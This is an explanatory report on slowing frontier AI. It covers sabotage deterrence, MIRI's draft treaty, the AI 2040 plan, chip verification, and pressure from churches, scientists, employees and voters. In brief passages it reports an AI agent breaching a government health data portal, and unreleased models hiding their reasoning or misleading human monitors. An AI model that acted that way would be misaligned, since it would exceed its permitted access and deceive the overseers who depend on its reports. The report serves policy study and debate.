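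The earlier example of two equal states shows how a threat could change their incentives. At C = 1, racing alone is worth 0.56 to a state and a mutual pause is worth 0.5, so each state races. Suppose the rival would disable a lone racer's project with probability *q*, leaving the racer with nothing. Racing alone is then worth 0.56 × (1 − *q*), which is less than 0.5 once *q* is above about 11 percent. A fairly unreliable threat would therefore be enough to deter a state from racing alone, provided the state believed it. The rival gets only 0.08 if it lets the race continue, so it has a motive to attack unless it expects the retaliation to be worse.

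The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objects that states may fail to detect a rival's decisive advance. Satellites can find a large data centre, but the advance may be a better algorithm that leaves no trace outside the building. A state could miss it, or attack because of a false alarm. Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja answer that deterrence doesn't require perfect information, and that spies and leaks already reveal a great deal about AI projects. Their reply is persuasive for a project that takes years and employs thousands of people. It is weaker if AI systems do most of the research and make a year's progress in weeks.

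Three analysts at RAND, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, doubted that sabotage would work well enough. A developer can keep copies of its weights and spread its work over many sites, so an attack might start a war and only delay the project. The nuclear comparison is also inexact, because mutual assured destruction deterred countries from using weapons they already had, while MAIM would have to stop a rival from building superintelligence. In 1963 and 1964 American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test and decided against it.

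The threat of sabotage could also encourage the behaviour it is meant to prevent. A state that fears sabotage has reason to hide its projects and finish them quickly, which would make verification harder and leave less time for safety work. Autonomous AI agents add another risk because they can enter foreign networks without permission. According to VOA, Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government's health data portals. If an agent entered a Chinese system this way while both governments were watching for sabotage, Beijing might mistake the accident for an attack. The incident channel would be the quickest way for Washington to explain that it was not one.

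## Treaties, international bodies and ways to check compliance

An incident channel may prevent a misunderstanding, and a threat of sabotage may deter a rival, but neither sets a limit on how fast a government may build AI. An agreement that set one would need four parts:

1. A precise limit, so that each party can tell whether an activity crosses it. "Keep AI under human control" is too vague, while "no training run above 10<sup>24</sup> calculations" is clear.
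2. A way to check that the other parties respect the limit.
3. A cost for breaking it that outweighs the gain.
4. A way to deal with countries and companies outside the agreement, which could otherwise build what the members have given up.

When violations are more likely to be detected, smaller penalties are enough to deter them. In the earlier example of two equal states, at C = 1, a penalty just above 0.06 deters a state that is sure to get caught. If the chance of detection is only 10 percent, the penalty has to exceed 0.6, which is more than racing alone is worth.

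Outsiders matter because a group can pause only for as long as its lead lasts. Even a joint American and Chinese pause might last only a couple of years before somebody else caught up, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

### What existing bodies can decide

In August 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI consists of 40 experts who each year summarise research on AI's risks and benefits, without prescribing policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss how to govern AI. Both deal only with civilian AI.

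The UN Security Council has much more power. It can impose sanctions or authorise force, and its decisions bind every UN member, but any of its five permanent members can veto them. Altman and Amodei briefed it on 23 September 2026, the Associated Press reported. Before that week's General Assembly, the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries had called for binding safety measures, but neither the United States nor China endorsed the idea, according to The Journal's *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety* (2026). Both are permanent members, so the Council can't impose such measures if either opposes them.

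The network of AI safety institutes is less formal. The Korea Times lists Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea and Singapore as members, and says Britain now manages the network. The institutes compare ways of testing models. Britain planned to publish its best practice at their July 2026 meeting, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. The network can't order a developer to do anything, but its work could help define a limit. Nine of the twelve leading AI companies have set thresholds for when they consider a model dangerous enough to need extra caution, but each company chooses its own.

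On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a global pact called the Manchester Compact. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out its four principles:

- AI does what people want, and people can notice when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
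- AI benefits the public and stays out of the hands of people who would misuse it.

AISI is to publish proposed standards before the Miami summit of the G20, a group of large economies. Britain will then lead the group and wants its members to sign the compact in November 2027. But Burnham said that waiting until then would be too slow, according to *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

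| Body | What it can decide | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | What its reports conclude | Nobody |
| Global Dialogue on AI Governance | What governments discuss | Nobody |
| UN Security Council | Sanctions or the use of force, unless a permanent member objects | All UN members |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Shared testing methods | Nobody |
| Manchester Compact, if the G20 adopts it | Common principles and standards | Probably its signatories, but only politically |

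The compact's third principle could become a way to check compliance, but Burnham announced no speed limit, no penalty and no rule for outsiders. The G20 has the advantage of including both the United States and China, but it works by consensus, and Trump has dismissed international guardrails (Associated Press, *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, 2026).

Weak agreements sometimes become stronger. Nicolas Miailhe points out in The Korea Times that the Vienna Convention of 1985 gave governments only common definitions and a forum to compare data on the ozone layer. Two years later, after scientists had reported the ozone hole, governments added the binding Montreal Protocol. This precedent is encouraging for AI only if equally clear evidence of danger appears while there is still time to act.

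### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably cause human extinction. They want to stop its development, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to make it safe. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium, but MIRI's text is much more detailed.

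The limits depend on how many calculations a training run uses:

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10<sup>22</sup> calculations | Free |
| Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it, and it may use only listed methods |
| Above 10<sup>24</sup> | Forbidden, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
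| More than 10<sup>23</sup> of further training on a model that already exists | Forbidden |

Training the leading models of 2026 takes about 10<sup>27</sup> calculations, a thousand times the maximum Scher and colleagues set. They set it low because nobody can reliably predict, before training a model, what it will be able to do.

To enforce these limits, governments would go through five steps:

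1. Within 120 days, each country finds every group of connected chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s and places it in a declared data centre. It gives the agreement's technical body a register of these chips, updates it every 90 days, and announces any transfer 14 days ahead.
2. Inspectors follow new chips from the factory to a declared data centre. A factory they can't monitor has to stop making AI chips.
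3. Inspectors watch what the declared chips do. If they can't tell, the owner has to switch the chips off.
4. Governments ban research into more efficient training, better AI chips, and ways to train large models on scattered computers. Inspectors interview researchers and follow where they work.
5. If a country suspects a hidden site, it can request a challenge inspection. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours of approval and can face up to 20 such inspections a year.

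Sixteen H100 chips cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would have to declare anything. At a realistic speed, the sixteen chips would take a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> calculations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>.

A serious weakness of challenge inspections is that the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The two countries are the only initial members of the agreement's Executive Council, which must approve each inspection unanimously. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of that treaty's council vote against it. Scher and colleagues partly make up for the weakness by letting both countries rely on their own spies and satellites, and a refusal would also look suspicious.

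Penalties begin with closer monitoring, the surrender of chips, and sanctions. As a last resort, members may sabotage a project through cyberattacks, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. They must state publicly what would make them stop, and they may not annex territory. Members also promise not to retaliate against one another for a justified attack. These terms would turn the threat behind Mutual Assured AI Malfunction into a written rule. A nuclear-armed country outside the agreement would not have made that promise, so an attack on it could still start a war.

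Countries outside the treaty normally couldn't buy AI chips or the machines to make them, though they could rent monitored chips in member countries. They could end the embargo on themselves by joining and accepting inspections. Like the Montreal Protocol's trade rules, the embargo would reward restraint. Taiwan, which neither Washington nor Beijing would expect to sign as a state, could accept inspections through a separate arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear plants.

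Scher and colleagues believe the agreement would work technically if governments adopted it now, but acknowledge that the political will is missing. They therefore also propose a version that begins with transparency and adds restrictions in stages. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version of their text, warns that its writers are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law.

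### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group doesn't think people can prevent superintelligence altogether, but believes they can slow it down until the world is ready.

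Development continues under supervision for most of that time. AI advances quickly in the early 2030s. In the middle of the decade, when models are as capable as human geniuses, the two governments pause development so that researchers can work on alignment. *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026) reports that people then put millions of these models to work. According to *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A*, people hand control to AI systems only once they are certain the systems are fully aligned.

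The plan also has all four parts of a binding agreement, though some are less definite than in MIRI's draft:

- The limit is a ban on runaway intelligence explosions, in the words of Rodriguez and Cox (2026), who introduce an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI faster and faster. People would find it harder to agree on when one had begun than on a number of calculations.
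- To check compliance, the two governments track 98.5 percent of AI chips through audited sites.
- The threatened cost is "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction". *5 Plan A scenarios* describes a proposal to concentrate computing power in particular countries outside the deal, watched by the military. A government that broke the deal could then presumably lose its chips there.
- Joint control of the chip supply restricts outsiders, who would have few other places to buy chips.

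The 1.5 percent of chips that escape tracking could still be dangerous. If the world had the equivalent of 20 million H100s, 1.5 percent would be 300,000. If these were gathered in one place and used efficiently, they could perform 10<sup>27</sup> calculations in less than six weeks, enough to train a leading model of 2026. But the monitored chips would have about 65 times as much computing power, and under Plan A their owners would keep developing AI, so a secret project would probably stay behind them. Under MIRI's complete halt, a secret project could take the lead.

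Critics have more doubts about the politics than the engineering. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that inspections can't give either country a reason to stay in the deal once technology and relative power have changed. He also disputes that the checks are "trustless", since each side would have to trust the first declaration of chips, the monitoring devices and the body that settles disputes. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan shows governments what everyone's chips are doing but has no procedure for deciding which uses to allow. MIRI's draft has such a procedure, but the procedure stops working whenever Washington and Beijing disagree.

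### Finding the chips

Both designs depend on keeping track of chips. Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group ControlAI and supports a ban on superintelligence, argues in Persuasion that AI can be traced, as nuclear weapons programmes can, because its supply chain is narrow and its data centres are huge.

Large data centres are easy to find. A data centre uses very roughly 1.4 kilowatts for each H100 chip, including cooling. A site with 100,000 of them uses about 140 megawatts, about as much as a city's homes, and its power lines and cooling equipment are visible from space. Miotti mentions that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. A cluster of 16 chips is harder to find because it needs only about 22 kilowatts, no more than two powerful home chargers for electric cars.

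Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find sites with as few as 10,000 H100 chips. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. For small sites, governments would have to rely on sales records, customs and police work.

Once inspectors know where a data centre is, they can count its chips and install cameras to check that none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that they could start immediately if governments let them in. The International Atomic Energy Agency already uses more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals to monitor nuclear material.

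A chip could also report its location. It would answer a coded message from a computer at a known place, and the delay would show how far away the chip could be. A signal can't travel faster than light, so a chip that answers within two milliseconds is at most 300 kilometres away. Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software by December 2025, but customers can choose whether to install it.

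### Finding out what the chips compute

Counting chips doesn't show whether they are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Chips that train a model together exchange far more data than chips that only run one, so inspectors could limit training by requiring slow cables between chips. This works less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model spends much of its training time producing answers, as it does for customers.

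Inspectors could also repeat part of the work. The owner declares which programs and data it used, and inspectors run randomly chosen pieces again to see whether they get the same result. If 5 percent of the declared pieces are false and inspectors repeat 60, the chance of finding at least one false piece is

1 − 0.95<sup>60</sup> ≈ 95 percent

Inspectors can check a large declared training run by repeating a small part of it. But they would need access to commercial secrets, and this method can't detect undeclared chips.

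A chip that securely records what it computes would be the most convenient solution, because inspectors wouldn't have to be stationed in the data centre. Aarne, Fist and Withers estimated in a 2024 report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that less secure versions could be ready within months, but that versions able to resist a state cheating in secret would take two to five years. More than a year later, Scher and colleagues saw no significant progress and still expected two to five years. Owners would then have to replace their chips or add the new devices to their old ones, which could take another one to four years.

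| Method | State of development | Time still needed |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power use | In use for large sites | None |
| Counting chips, cameras and seals | Possible now, with permission to enter | Weeks or months to organise |
| Location reports from chips | Early commercial software | Longer to make it resist tampering |
| Repeating declared work | Research prototypes | Uncertain |
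| Secure records on the chip | Partly developed | Two to five years, then installation |
| Whistleblower protection | Exists in some national laws | As long as governments take to agree |

The AI Futures Project assumes that researchers can develop the necessary technology in one to two years. This seems optimistic because, according to Friedman, the project itself classifies core work on inspections, reliable reporting and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

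Two longer studies published in July 2025 examined how countries could verify AI agreements: *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues at the Oxford Martin School, and *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker, Kulp and colleagues. Baker, Kulp and colleagues describe six largely independent methods, based on chips, on separate devices attached to them, and on people. They warn that some of the technology has yet to be built or thoroughly tested. If the methods' failures are independent, six methods that each miss half of all violations would together miss fewer than 2 percent.

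### Whistleblowers

People who work on a secret project can reveal things that cameras can't record. MIRI's draft would forbid retaliation against them, cancel secrecy contracts that prevent them from reporting, and offer them and their families asylum abroad.

Suppose that 500 people work on a secret project and each has a 0.5 percent chance of reporting it in a given year. The chance that at least one of them reports it that year is 1 − 0.995<sup>500</sup>, or about 92 percent. With 20 people, it is less than 10 percent. Large projects are therefore much harder to keep secret, but a secret project could be small if AI systems did most of the research.

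The example also depends on people feeling free to speak. If they don't, even a large project can stay hidden for years, as the Soviet biological weapons programme did. An offer of asylum helps only people who can leave the country.

### Why a fixed limit loses its effect

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number needed for a given capability has fallen by about two-thirds each year. If that continues, a model that takes *N* calculations today will take *N*/3<sup>*t*</sup> after *t* years:

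| Years from now | Calculations for a model that takes 10<sup>26</sup> today | Chips able to do what 16 H100s can do today |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10<sup>26</sup> | 16 |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.8 |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 0.6 |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 0.07 |

After a little over four years, anyone could train this model without exceeding MIRI's limit of 10<sup>24</sup>. To remain equally strict, the limit would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> in two years. Inspectors would also have to look for ever smaller groups of chips, and within three years even a single H100 would exceed the chip threshold.

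The decline may also be uneven. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the calculations needed by a factor of about seven, or nearly two years' worth of progress at once. An agreement that lowered its limit on a steady schedule would be too permissive after another such jump.

This is why Scher and colleagues want to restrict research as well as chips. If a research ban slowed efficiency gains from threefold to 1.2-fold a year, a hundredfold improvement would take about 25 years instead of four. But governments would have to control ideas, which don't require factories or show up in electricity use. American courts have never settled whether the government may declare privately discovered nuclear information secret, so a ban on publishing AI research would probably face a constitutional challenge.

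Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can lower the limits immediately, but only for 30 days unless the United States and China agree to keep the change. A treaty could instead lower the limits automatically each year unless both countries agreed not to, so that disagreement between them would make the limits stricter.

### Secret projects

Cheating is the usual objection to any treaty, and how much it matters depends on the size of the secret data centre. At the same realistic speed, 1,000 hidden H100s could exceed MIRI's maximum in 12 days, but would need more than three years to reach 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. With 10,000 chips, reaching 10<sup>26</sup> would take about four months. An agreement can therefore still work despite some cheating with small numbers of chips, if inspectors reliably find the larger sites.

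That margin disappears as training becomes more efficient. After two more years at the present rate, the 1,000 chips could train the same model in about four months. Miotti and the AI Futures Project both warn that tracking will eventually fail, perhaps within a few years according to Miotti and after about ten according to the AI Futures Project. Cheating could therefore become easier while a country waits for perfect verification.

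### Power in the hands of the enforcers

An institution able to shut down any AI data centre could abuse that power. MIRI's draft puts the United States and China in charge of the main decisions, lets inspectors follow researchers' careers, and allows for chips that the Executive Council can disable remotely. Amendments bind all members once the Council agrees, even if other countries object.

Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling a superintelligence that obeys them. Their proposal also leaves most inspections to national governments and gives each Council member a veto. This limits what the technical body can do against the United States or China, but gives other countries little protection. India or France would have little reason to accept rules that two rivals could change without them. The proposal allows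 the Council to admit more members, which would make the agreement fairer but would also let more countries block an inspection.

### What the world would give up

A halt could also delay medicines, scientific discoveries and economic growth. Scher and colleagues accept this drawback and try to reduce it by letting people keep using today's models and letting researchers build specialised systems for work such as drug discovery. But a specialised system can't replace every benefit of a more general one, and a halt would still harm people whose illnesses a future model might have cured.

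Whether that loss is worth accepting depends on how dangerous AI is and how much safer a delay would make it. Scher and colleagues argue that even a 10 percent risk of extinction justifies a halt. Their argument is weaker if the risk is much smaller or if researchers can't learn to make superintelligence safe without building more advanced models. Under Plan A, people give up fewer benefits because they keep developing and using AI before 2040, but they face more powerful systems while safety research is unfinished.

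## Churches, scientists, employees and the public

People have to judge for themselves whether the benefits of faster AI are worth the danger, because no calculation can settle it. Churches, scientists and others try to influence that judgment through moral authority, the power to change what people think is permissible. Unlike a court, which can close a laboratory even if its owner believes he has done nothing wrong, a bishop or a Nobel laureate has to persuade the owner or someone who can give him orders.

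Moral authority could affect the pace of AI in four ways:

- Votes: citizens elect politicians who promise to restrain AI.
- Recruitment and resignation: skilled people refuse to work for a developer, or leave it.
- Professional norms: researchers come to see certain work as disreputable, as most biologists do with heritable genome editing.
- Legitimacy: governments find it easier to pass a law or keep a treaty that people think is right.

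### Pope Leo XIV and the Vatican

The Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members but no power over any AI company. In January 2025, under Pope Francis, two Vatican offices warned in the note *Antiqua et Nova* that autonomous weapons could threaten humanity's survival. Francis's successor, Leo XIV, was elected that May and within days called AI one of humanity's biggest challenges.

On 25 May 2026 Pope Leo published his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. He writes that prudence and sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI" are forms of care for people and do not mean opposing progress. He wants politics to be "capable of slowing things down when everything is accelerating". He also wants to "disarm" AI, which includes freeing it from a race for ever more powerful algorithms. Leo said he chose such a forceful word because the moment called for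 "awakening consciences", according to Pontifical Mission Societies' *Pope Leo Issues 'Magnifica humanitas' Urging the Disarmament of AI* (2026).

The remark about a slower pace concerns how quickly people adopt AI. Hospitals and schools could delay using new models while developers kept training stronger ones. Leo's criticism of the race itself is more relevant to superintelligence, but he doesn't pair it with a limit that an inspector could check.

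AI companies responded politely to the encyclical. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its launch, and church leaders have met technology executives for almost a decade in the "Minerva Dialogues", according to *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (USCCB, 2026), a report from the American bishops' conference. In *Address of the Holy Father Leo XIV* (2026), the pope thanked Olah and accepted his invitation to "walk together". But when developers paused training later that year, they cited security failures and safety standards as their reasons.

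The American government's mixed response to the encyclical suggests that politicians can respect the Church's moral authority and still ignore its conclusions. Vice President JD Vance, a Catholic, had said in 2025 that the government was "not equipped to provide moral leadership" on AI and that the Church was, according to the Washington Examiner's *On AI, the pope and the president agree more than you think* (2026). He called the encyclical "very profound", though he had read only parts of it, America Magazine (2026) reports. David Sacks praised its concern for human dignity but asked how anyone would keep governments from using their power over AI to censor and spy on citizens, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026). Trump called fears of AI going rogue a "hoax". Leo answered in September that experts' concerns were not "fake news", according to La Nación's *Contradicting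 Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'*.

The Church may have more influence over a longer period. In August, Leo XIV spoke to Catholic legislators (*Address of His Holiness Pope Leo XIV to Participants in the Meeting*, 2026). In late October he told scientists at the Vatican that the future of AI was not predetermined and that people could reject dangerous uses, according to Mediafax's *Papa Leon al XIV-lea, avertisment privind inteligența artificială*. If enough officials believed him, they would have more reason to fund the verification research that fatalism discourages.

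### Two appeals from scientists

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, published an open letter asking developers to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. Roussel and colleagues recount that more than 30,000 people signed, including the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The signatories wanted governments to step in if developers did not agree quickly. No developer announced a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk signed the letter and founded xAI the same year. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5 but did not present this as a response to the letter.

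In October 2025 the institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*. Its signatories, who include Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. No country had enacted such a ban by the end of November 2026, though the bill from Sanders and Casar would go further.

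The 2023 letter asked companies to give something up immediately, and within weeks it was clear that they had refused. The Statement has no deadline, so its supporters can keep campaigning for it. It also concerns a system that nobody has built, which makes it easier to sign. Its weakness is that nobody has said how many scientists make a consensus or who would count them.

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that if the United States alone stopped, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". This is a good argument against a unilateral ban, but the signatories did not limit their demand to one country.

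Scientists have had more effect on what people in the industry are willing to say than on what they build. Two months after the pause letter, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Chief executives could now talk about catastrophe and remain respectable, but building the technology still carried no stigma. A researcher who trains a stronger model can still expect admiration and higher pay, whereas biologists condemned He Jiankui for editing human embryos.

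Some expert appeals ask for preparation rather than a slowdown. In July 2026, more than 200 economists, AI researchers, executives and Nobel laureates urged governments and businesses to prepare for an economic transformation that could be larger and faster than the Industrial Revolution, according to CMS's *‘We Must Act Now’* (2026).

### "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to back international work on "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", according to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Automated AI development means AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The employees wanted these tools in case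 a slowdown became necessary, but were not asking for an immediate one (Nolan, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, 2026).

The signatories included Amodei himself, Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, and the OpenAI co-founders John Schulman and Wojciech Zaremba, according to Business Today's *AI creators ask for slowdown*. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It was therefore more a joint request from employers and staff than a protest against employers, and is weak evidence of what employees could achieve against their companies' wishes.

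More than 1,300 people eventually signed the letter. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training partly in response to the growing concern, while both were said to be working on more powerful models. Security incidents at both companies had already given them a reason to pause, so nobody can tell how much the letter influenced the decision.

### Coxon's resignation and the staff who want training to stop

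Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September. He wrote that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives sound calmer in the press than in private, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with him. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) reports that Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to PBS.

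His colleagues were not surprised. "Jacob took the group chat public," one of them wrote in a message quoted in The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026). Some employees at the leading companies began urging their executives to pause development until proper safeguards were in place. That week Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and four days after the resignation Amodei published his first essay on pacing. The timing suggests that Coxon made it harder for the two executives to stay silent, though Amodei had already signed the July letter and may have been planning to speak anyway.

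In late November Axios reported that researchers and executives at OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over whether to keep developing the most advanced models. Axios had spoken to more than two dozen people, according to Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns*. Some insiders wanted new training to stop. According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, sources described unreleased models that hid their reasoning or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors.

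OpenAI answered that its new safety requirements could slow releases, and Anthropic said it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Anthropic had disclosed its delay in pre-training a month earlier, so the Axios report can't have caused it. Two dozen sources also can't show how many of the companies' thousands of employees want a halt. In response to the report, Casar said Americans deserved to hear from the employees directly, and Senator Brian Schatz called it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until the next year to act.

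### Why employees have not gone on strike

Few people can train a frontier model, so a developer would struggle if its best researchers jointly stopped work. In 2018 Google employees won a dispute over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage with AI. About 4,000 protested and about a dozen resigned, and Google let the contract lapse and promised not to build AI for weapons. However, other companies, including Palantir, continued the work, and Google dropped its promise in February 2025.

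In November 2023, nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave unless the board reinstated Sam Altman, and he returned within days. But Microsoft had offered them jobs, and they were protecting the value of their shares. A strike for slower AI would put those shares at risk, and no rival would support it with job offers. Many researchers are also foreigners whose right to stay in the United States depends on their jobs.

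Employees would also have to strike at several companies at once. If only Anthropic's researchers stopped, OpenAI and Google would carry on, and the strikers would weaken the employer that many of them consider the most careful. The employees do not agree on a demand either. Most who signed "Pacing the Frontier" endorsed only having the means to slow down.

People who agree may still fail to act because they don't know how many others agree. Suppose that 1,000 researchers would each stop work if at least 400 did, but each believes that only 100 would. Nobody stops, although all of them are willing. Google and OpenAI employees described a similar problem in a joint letter on military AI in early 2026. They wrote that the government's attempt to divide their companies "only works if none of us know where the others stand", according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign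 open letter*.

The researchers could solve this problem with a pledge that took effect only once 400 people had signed it, much as the Montreal Protocol took effect only once enough countries had joined. Staff at several companies have begun to organise. The Irish Times reports that one group, the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, wants "stronger safeguards".

Legal risks make organising harder. In 2024 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that confidentiality agreements kept them from voicing their concerns, as reported in South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. California has since given whistleblowers some protection, but this covers reporting a danger, not refusing to work. American law protects most strikes over pay and working conditions, though it might not protect one over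 how fast a company improves its product.

The threat of a strike will also weaken as AI systems take over more of the research, because a developer will be able to manage longer without its researchers. Employees who want to use their scarce skills to slow AI therefore have more power now than they are likely to have later.

### What Americans tell pollsters

Three surveys from 2025 found that Americans were worried about AI and preferred caution:

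| Pollster | Sample and date | What people were asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 3,128 US adults, April–May 2025 | Whether the government should keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible even with fewer rules | 80% for keeping the rules, 9% for speed |
| Pew Research Center | 5,023 US adults, June 2025 | Whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, 38% equally both |
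| Future of Life Institute | 2,000 US adults, September–October 2025 | How superhuman AI should be developed | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

The Gallup question is the most useful because it mentions a drawback, but respondents did not have to consider that China might overtake the United States. The institute behind the third poll campaigns for a ban, and its 64 percent figure includes both people who would accept superintelligence under certain conditions and people who never would. All three surveys were conducted before the Hugging Face break-in.

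The wording of a poll question can change the result a good deal. Roussel and colleagues report that about 60 percent of Americans supported the six-month pause proposed in 2023. When the research group Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 adults a more balanced question that spring, 51 percent were in favour.

A poll also doesn't measure how much people care. A voter may want slower AI development but choose a candidate because of food prices or immigration. A politician can then ignore that voter's opinion of AI without losing the vote.

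### The midterm elections of 2026

By September 2026 AI had become a major election issue, partly because Americans in both parties objected to the rapid construction of data centres, according to an Associated Press report in La Nación. People oppose data centres mainly because of electricity bills, water use and noise. Their opposition can slow the growth of compute even if they aren't thinking about superintelligence, though a developer blocked in one town may build in another.

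Democrats went into the election divided over AI. A senior member of the House energy committee wanted to freeze data-centre construction, while Representative Josh Gottheimer wanted to keep building to stay ahead of China. Casar warned the party not to let "the AI money silence us". Many senior Democrats preferred to wait until the next Congress to propose a law on frontier AI, according to a newsletter reproduced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office.

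In November the Democrats won control of both houses of Congress. The president's party has lost House seats in every midterm since 1938 except 1998 and 2002, so the win alone is no evidence that AI changed the result. To detect an effect, researchers would have to compare similar districts where candidates took different positions on AI, or ask voters what decided their choice. AI clearly affected what candidates argued about, but that is weaker evidence than either of these that it affected who won.

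### The nuclear freeze campaign

Americans have tried to stop an arms race through mass protest before. In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an arms-control researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with checks on each side. Because the freeze would bind both countries, her supporters could answer the charge that they wanted the United States to disarm alone.

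On 12 June 1982 up to a million people demonstrated in New York. That year voters approved the nuclear freeze in nine of the ten states where it was on the ballot, and in 1983 America's Catholic bishops called for a similar halt. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983, but the Senate rejected one in October. Polls had shown large majorities in favour of the freeze, but President Ronald Reagan opposed it and won 49 of 50 states in 1984. The superpowers never adopted the freeze, but in 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that abolished a class of missiles.

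Historians disagree about how much the protesters contributed. Lawrence Wittner argues that they pushed Reagan towards negotiation. Robert McFarlane, one of Reagan's national security advisers, told Wittner that the White House had seen the campaign as a threat to funding for new weapons and to Reagan's re-election. The political scientist Beth Fischer puts more weight on Reagan's own fear of accidental war, especially after a NATO exercise in November 1983 alarmed Soviet leaders. Others credit the American military build-up, or Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted inspections that earlier Soviet leaders had refused.

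These explanations are partly compatible. Public pressure may have made Reagan readier to talk, but the talks succeeded only once the Soviet Union had a leader who wanted an agreement. A similar campaign about AI might persuade an American president to negotiate, but it could do much less to influence the Chinese government, which does not allow such protests. It might also be too slow, since seven years passed between Forsberg's proposal and the treaty, and many people in the AI industry expect superintelligence sooner than that.

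### Competence and mandate

Critics can object that a pope knows little about neural networks and that nobody elected him, or the people who sign open letters, to decide how fast AI should develop. Parolin (2026), the Vatican's secretary of state, answers the first objection by quoting Pope Leo as saying that the encyclical came from listening to scientists and engineers, as well as to political leaders, parents and teachers.

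The decision is only partly technical. Hinton puts the chance that AI will end humanity within thirty years at 10 to 20 percent, according to The Korea Times. Understanding neural networks may help someone judge whether that estimate is too high, but an engineer has no more authority than a priest or a voter to decide whether a company may impose such a risk on people who never agreed to it.

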